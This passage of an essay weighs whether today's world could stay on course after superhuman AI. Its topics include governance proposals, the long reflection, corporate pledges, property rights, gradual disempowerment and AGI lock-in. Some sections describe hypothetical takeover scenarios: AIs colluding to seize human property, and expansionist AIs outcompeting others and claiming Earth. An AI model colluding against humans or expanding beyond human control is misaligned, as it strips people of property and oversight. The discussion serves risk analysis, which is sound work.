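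A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public, for example in science and medicine. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes its members will sign the compact at a summit that November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham admitted the world could not wait until then to act.

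The compact will need American support to have much effect on the leading developers, and President Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his September post that AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART" president. That month, Trump and several executives agreed on measures that rely mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. MIRI still sees some hope despite such opposition, because political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss.

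Neither Guterres nor Burnham has proposed a limit on how capable AI may become. Guterres said that governance must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself", which assumes that the technology will keep changing. Burnham wants people to stay in control of AI, but AI under human control could still automate most work or invent new weapons if its owners told it to. Even if both initiatives succeeded completely, the transition to a world with superhuman AI would still happen, though it might be safer.

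### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a pause, the "long reflection", that could last far longer than any of these. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to almost nothing, then avoid irreversible decisions, such as how to settle other star systems, until people had worked out what is worth doing. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes suggested lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "a million years". These figures are best read as how long it would be worth waiting if necessary, not as forecasts of how long people would need.

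Unlike MIRI's halt, the long reflection could take place in a world that already has superhuman AI. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes MacAskill imagining that people would by then have far more technological power and "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", but would spend tens of thousands of years without really trying to expand to the stars. That world would deliberately use only some of its abilities, but it would have left the course of the 2020s long before the pause began.

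Robin Hanson objects that preventing irreversible change would take a stifling world government. People's small choices influence one another and, within decades, add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Nobody decided all at once that most people should live in cities, for example, but reversing that now would be extremely difficult. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would have to control far more of daily life than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

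People can live with little change, since most societies before the industrial revolution changed slowly by modern standards. But those societies had no superhuman AI that could give them new options, and no government had to prevent change across the whole world at once.

Defenders of the long reflection could answer that it would forbid only a few large projects. A ban on settling other star systems might need little interference in daily life, because a launch would be hard to hide. But for thousands of years people would still be free to change their politics, families, technology and perhaps their own bodies, so the world would not stay the same. Preventing those changes too would require the government Hanson fears, which would be a singleton.

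Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, finds a related problem at the start of the plan. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People would have to decide whether to create either one before the long reflection could begin, yet this is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, warn that the long reflection sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a freeze on physical progress might also damage moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of waiting.

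Ord and MacAskill intend the pause to be temporary. Once people had decided what to do, they would act on it, and the result could be a civilization spread across many stars. Even a million-year reflection would therefore be what Ord calls a delay rather than a permanent stable state.

A recent alternative, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, would place the pause before superhuman AI is developed. It argues that people are too flawed to build very powerful technologies yet, partly because they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realize how bad they are. Correcting these flaws could take a long time and might never succeed. Such a pause could begin in a world much like today's, but superhuman AI would not exist during it.

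## Whether familiar institutions could survive superhuman AI

Familiar institutions might last even if nobody held AI back through blocking, deterrence or treaties. People could use superhuman AI freely while the same laws, companies and habits continued to organize their lives, much as Parliament and the Bank of England lasted through Britain's industrial revolution. Technology would change quickly, but someone from the 2020s would still recognize the patterns of ownership, government and daily life.

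### The cage-free egg pledge

Corporate animal welfare pledges are a good test of this idea. In 2015 McDonald's pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American restaurants. McDonald's (2024) announced that it had reached this goal two years early, after buying almost two billion eggs in 2023. Campaigners who win such pledges need to know how long companies will keep them, because a pledge that lapses early helps fewer hens.

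Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, advise campaigners to treat a pledge's effects after AI transforms the world as roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to persist. After the transformation there might be no McDonald's, and eventually no eggs or cages. Vaintrob and West wrote the review in two or three days and present its conclusions as best guesses.

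They illustrate the advice with an existing estimate of what the charity Anima International achieves in Poland, which puts the median relevance of pledges at 37 years. Their alternative curve, which allows for AI making pledges obsolete, cuts this to 9 years, though they call it oversimplified. If a pledge with a median life of *m* years faces the same risk every year, the chance that it still matters after *t* years is

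$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/m}.$$

With a median survival time of 37 years, the yearly risk is about 1.9% and the chance of surviving 25 years is 63%. With a median of 9 years, the yearly risk is about 7.4% and the chance of surviving 25 years is 15%.

Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animal welfare, replied in the comments with six possible outcomes for 2050. Several of them refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do roughly any cognitive work people can. Michael Dickens, who also rejects any middle ground between stalled progress and a radically strange world, then gave rough probabilities for the six:

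| Outcome in 2050 | Could the pledge still matter? | Has AGI left the world on its old course? | Dickens's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | No | 65% |
| People remain but eat entirely different food | No | No | 15% |
| Radical change, and people no longer want McDonald's | No | No | Low |
| Radical change, but McDonald's survives | Yes | No | Low |
| AGI matters about as much as the internet | Yes | Yes | Practically zero |
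| Nobody has built AGI | Yes | There is no AGI | 15% |

Bollard did not think the three outcomes in which the pledge might endure were obviously less likely than the others. Even if he is right, this is limited support for an unchanged world, because only one of the three, the comparison with the internet, describes a world that has AGI and stays on course. Another has no AGI, and in the third a single company survives while nearly everything around it changes.

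West doubted that the pledge would last even if McDonald's did. Companies had felt justified in abandoning their pledges when egg prices rose by about 40%, and a company whose new managers were robots would have a much better excuse. West also expected that a world able to run McDonald's without workers would soon find something more profitable than battery cages. The pledge would then forbid a practice nobody wanted to use, and the new practice might be crueler.

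Another commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that the pledge could become irrelevant for a happier reason. If automation made customers rich enough, they might not notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs, and restaurants would buy them with or without a pledge. In both cases McDonald's could keep its promise, but the promise would no longer protect any hens.

### The same people with the same tastes

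Dickens found it implausible that McDonald's would survive such rapid change, since nobody a thousand years ago could have imagined it. St Jules answered that a culture can change completely in a thousand years, but not in ten. Most of the same people would still be alive, including those who grew up with McDonald's and those who distrust meat substitutes. At present death rates, more than nine in ten people alive today would still be alive in a decade.

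St Jules suspects that values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, and less because individuals change their minds. If so, medicine that greatly extended life could make old habits last longer than they would without AI. This argument is better than a general appeal to inertia because it rests on a mechanism that superhuman AI might strengthen.

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* applies similar reasoning to meat. Robots and better genetics would make farmed meat cheaper, so animal farming could survive even if advanced AI made cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, very cheap, contrary to what many people expect. Someone with a millionaire's income who could eat farmed meat all year for $10, or cultivated meat for $10.25, would choose whichever they liked better, and only 13% of today's consumers say they would prefer cultivated meat. The post therefore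 estimates an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible and, if it does, a 40% chance that cultivated meat or another method without living animals supplies most of the market, for a combined chance of 32%.

The estimate assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist. One critic in the comments argues that a company mining Venus would send robots that tolerate the heat and think faster, rather than make the planet habitable for human miners, and that these robots wouldn't eat meat. People on Earth might still eat eggs for breakfast while most economic activity had nothing to do with them. The critic also says that many people in AI safety imagine good futures in which some humans live as the Amish do today, recognizably but with little influence on events.

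Human tastes are therefore good evidence that parts of daily life could stay familiar for a generation, but we can infer little from them about who would own the robots.

### Whether owners would stay on top

Some writers expect capital, meaning factories, data centers and software as well as the money to buy them, to matter more than ever after AGI. Today it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far surpassed it. Once AI can do the work of the best engineers, anyone who can pay for enough chips can run as many copies of the AI as they like. A poor but gifted newcomer would then have nothing to sell that the rich couldn't get more cheaply from a machine. The people who owned the most when AI replaced labor might remain the richest permanently,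 in a wealthy society with almost no social mobility.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why inequality from capital accumulation has corrected itself so far. As long as machines need workers, the return on capital falls and wages rise when the rich accumulate more of it. If robots can fully replace workers, additional robots stay useful however many there are, and the share of income that goes to their owners approaches 100%.

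Suppose capital earns a return *r* and a family saves a fraction *s* of its income. Its wealth then grows as

$$W(t) = W_0\,e^{s r t}.$$

If two families start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year, but one saves 90% of its income and the other 80%, the first is 7.4 times as rich as the second after a century and about 400 times as rich after three. In an economy that still needed workers, the return would fall as both families saved, and the gap would grow more slowly.

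Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For income in the United States, it is 0.42 before redistribution. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate, because company ownership is already concentrated. This result depends on certain assumptions, and they think a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could prevent it.

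In a society like this, only the ranking of families would stay the same. Output could grow explosively, and labor's share of income would nearly vanish. So the world's trajectory would have changed even if the law perfectly protected every current owner.

### Whether property rights would hold

The law might not protect people's property. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit observes that most economic models assume property is secure. In practice, ownership is often a row in a database kept by a government or company. The row is worth something only as long as a state has the force to uphold it, the ability to notice violations and the will to act as an independent enforcer. Owners have quickly lost their property when totalitarian, communist and colonial governments took power.

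Kulveit doubts that companies would keep their present form either. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because managing people is sometimes cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task. AI could greatly reduce both costs, so companies might become much larger or smaller, or the idea of a company might stop making sense. McDonald's could disappear in this way even if people still liked hamburgers as much as they do now.

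Kulveit also warns that unexamined assumptions add up quickly. If a forecast takes the most likely answer to each of ten questions, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 0.6% of the time if the answers are independent. The true figure could be much higher, because the answers are related. For example, a state strong enough to enforce contracts after AGI would probably also protect property.

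Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but rejects their scenario. It requires, among other things, that humans keep owning nearly all capital, invest sensibly while surrounded by far more capable minds, and have their claims respected indefinitely and without limit. If AIs could own property, the best investors among them would soon own most of it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares human legal claims on a superintelligence to waving a card that reads "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

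In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs should have property rights because a stake in the legal system would give them a reason not to seize what humans own. Mowshowitz replies that powerful groups have often taken the wealth of weaker ones while respecting each other's, and that AIs could likewise agree to seize human property and leave their own alone. Assadi's argument works best if AIs can't easily tell which property claims they could cancel without endangering the rest, but the line between humans and AIs seems easy to draw.

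Property might also survive because the AI's makers want it to. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* defends, as one possibility among many, a future in which AI stays aligned in roughly today's sense. It would follow its developer's written specification as the developer intended, and would not redistribute the world's wealth on moral grounds. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly doubts that superintelligences will level out human inequalities, because they would do so only if their developers told them to rely on their own moral judgment.

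These are reasons to think AI itself might leave property alone, but owners would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the specification. Owners have stronger protection today because governments that seize property at will tend to drive away the people and investment they need.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on that need for people. It argues that humans could lose control of society without any AI rebelling, as AI replaces human labor and thought in the economy, culture and government. People influence these systems partly through explicit means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even where nobody can vote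 it out.

Strikes put less pressure on a government when labor's share of output is small. Labor receives about 53% of the output of American business. As a crude estimate, if half of all workers stopped working, output would fall by about a quarter, and probably by more because machines would stand idle. If labor's share were 2%, the same strike would reduce output by about 1%. A government could ignore the second strike, even if workers had the same right to strike in both cases.

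Changes in one system can also speed up changes in another. Companies that rely on AI could use their wealth to influence the law and the media, and the resulting laws and opinions could favor still more use of AI. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each manager or minister who replaces a person with a cheaper and more reliable system may be making a sensible decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about delegation in general, but adds that dependence on AI doesn't have to end in a loss of power.

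*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way government could keep its familiar institutions while people lose control over decisions. Public outrage over selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials hand more decisions to AI. People get out of practice at governing, and eventually they can't challenge the AI's decisions competently. Parliament, elections and the constitution remain in place, but people's votes and formal authority no longer affect what happens.

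The process could begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient but their output reflects values that their human members don't share, important work could drift away from human values.

The drift might stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress while people gradually lose influence. But people losing their jobs and influence would notice, and for some years they would still have enough power to do something about it. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work. And a government can treat its citizens well even when it has income that doesn't come from their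 labor, as Norway does with its oil money.

These examples are encouraging but limited. Working people vote for pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and Norway was a democracy with a strong labor movement before it found oil. Its government still needs Norwegians to run the country. No state has ever been able to do without its entire population, so no historical case tests the argument directly.

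### How a gentle transition could end badly

A contributor to LessWrong argues that things could go badly even if the first decades went well. The contributor optimistically assumes that AI improves gradually, superintelligent systems are moderately kind, strong defenses contain the worst accidents, and Earth becomes a protected zone with something like property rights. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority is in charge. The contributor guesses that under these conditions, most biological humans would die or have to give up their humanity within 10 to 80 years.

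The reason is natural selection among machines. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and some will want to expand more than others. Suppose a fraction *x₀* of AIs are expansionist and multiply *a* times as fast each year as the rest. After *t* years their share *x* satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\,a^{t}.$$

If one AI in a thousand is expansionist at first, and expansionists multiply 10% faster than the others, they make up half the population after about 72 years. With a 50% advantage, this takes about 17 years. Kindness toward humans uses resources, so it would tend to become rarer. Once the AIs had claimed everything else in the solar system, the protected zone would be the only part left to take. Human empires have rarely left weaker peoples' land alone when they wanted it.

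The contributor accepts that superintelligent minds could probably foresee this and agree to stop it, but they would have to do so while the AIs that cared about anything besides expansion were still in the majority. At machine speeds, hundreds of generations might pass in a year. Another commenter doubts that anyone can plan this far ahead, arguing that someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 could not have foreseen aircraft or nuclear weapons, and that a detailed plan for the next three centuries would probably have made things worse.

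The estimate of 10 to 80 years is a guess by someone who admits to being very uncertain, and the process would take centuries if expansionists had only a small advantage. But the argument does show that a version of the present could last only as long as someone was able to stop every faction that tried to outgrow the rest.

### How AI could make an order last

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve almost any set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

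Past regimes ended partly because their founders died and their successors wanted different things. Written constitutions helped preserve the founders' aims, but later generations had to interpret them in situations the founders never imagined. An AI that understood the founders' values could answer new questions as they would have, and it wouldn't age. If computers could simulate a human brain, the founders might leave copies of themselves for people to consult.

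Digital records also allow error correction. An institution could keep many copies of its values in different places, compare them regularly and restore any that differed from the majority. If there are *n* copies (an odd number) and each has an independent chance *ε* of going wrong between checks, the chance that most of them go wrong at once is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,\varepsilon^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}.$$

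If each copy of the AI's values has a 1% chance of error between yearly checks, a set of five has about a 0.1% chance of failing in a century but would almost certainly fail within a million years. A set of fifteen has less than a one in a million chance of failing even over a million years. Human leaders can't maintain restraint nearly as reliably. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a hacker or a misleading argument could affect every copy in the same way. Copying also can't fix a mistake in the original values.

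The institution would also need loyal enforcers. Dictators depend on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Aligned AI would not refuse, and it could watch for rebellion everywhere at once. If the institution held most of the world's military and economic power, no outside group could overthrow it either, barring a natural catastrophe or contact with another civilization.

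This depends on solving alignment much more completely than anyone has so far. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main claim also concerns feasibility, so it doesn't show that anyone would choose to do this. But people might lock in parts of the present without meaning to make them permanent. Vaintrob and West worry about laws and treaties that require historical practices to continue. For example, the US Department of Agriculture already buys surplus farm products. If AI enforced a similar rule indefinitely, farmers might keep producing eggs that nobody ate.

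West adds that locking in a rule can prevent improvement. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth gives every being a right against certain changes to its genes. If the declaration became permanent law, it might stop people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain.

### Whether a frozen world counts as unchanged

Suppose that in 2040 the major powers agreed to have loyal AI preserve the world as it was, with the same borders, constitutions, population and standard of living. This world could reasonably be called unchanged, because each attribute of its trajectory would stay at a familiar level, and someone from the 2020s would still recognize it after a century or ten thousand years. It would also be a stable equilibrium, since the AI would reverse any disturbance. No other way of staying on course corrects disturbances as strongly.

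The case against is that change is part of the present. Economies grow, governments lose elections, and people abandon customs their grandparents took for granted. If someone had frozen the world of 1926 in this way, European empires would still rule most of Africa and French women would still be unable to vote. That world would be familiar to people from 1926, but the trends that led to the present would have stopped. Baum and colleagues' definition of a status quo trajectory covers trends too, and abruptly ending both growth and reform would surely be a radical change.

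A defender could answer that the AI might preserve rules instead of results. It could guarantee elections, free speech and competitive markets, and let people do what they liked within those rules. Growth and reform would continue, so the world would stay much closer to its present course. This would also avoid the worst feature of freezing the world of 1926, because people could still correct injustices they had not yet recognized.

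But those rules would allow further technological change, including kinds that could end the familiar world. To prevent that, the AI would have to forbid some inventions and some uses of AI, whatever voters wanted, and protect its own mandate from them. People can change present constitutions through amendment, revolution and slow reinterpretation, and have done all three. Citizens living under permanent rules might not notice the difference for decades, until a large majority wanted to change a rule and couldn't.
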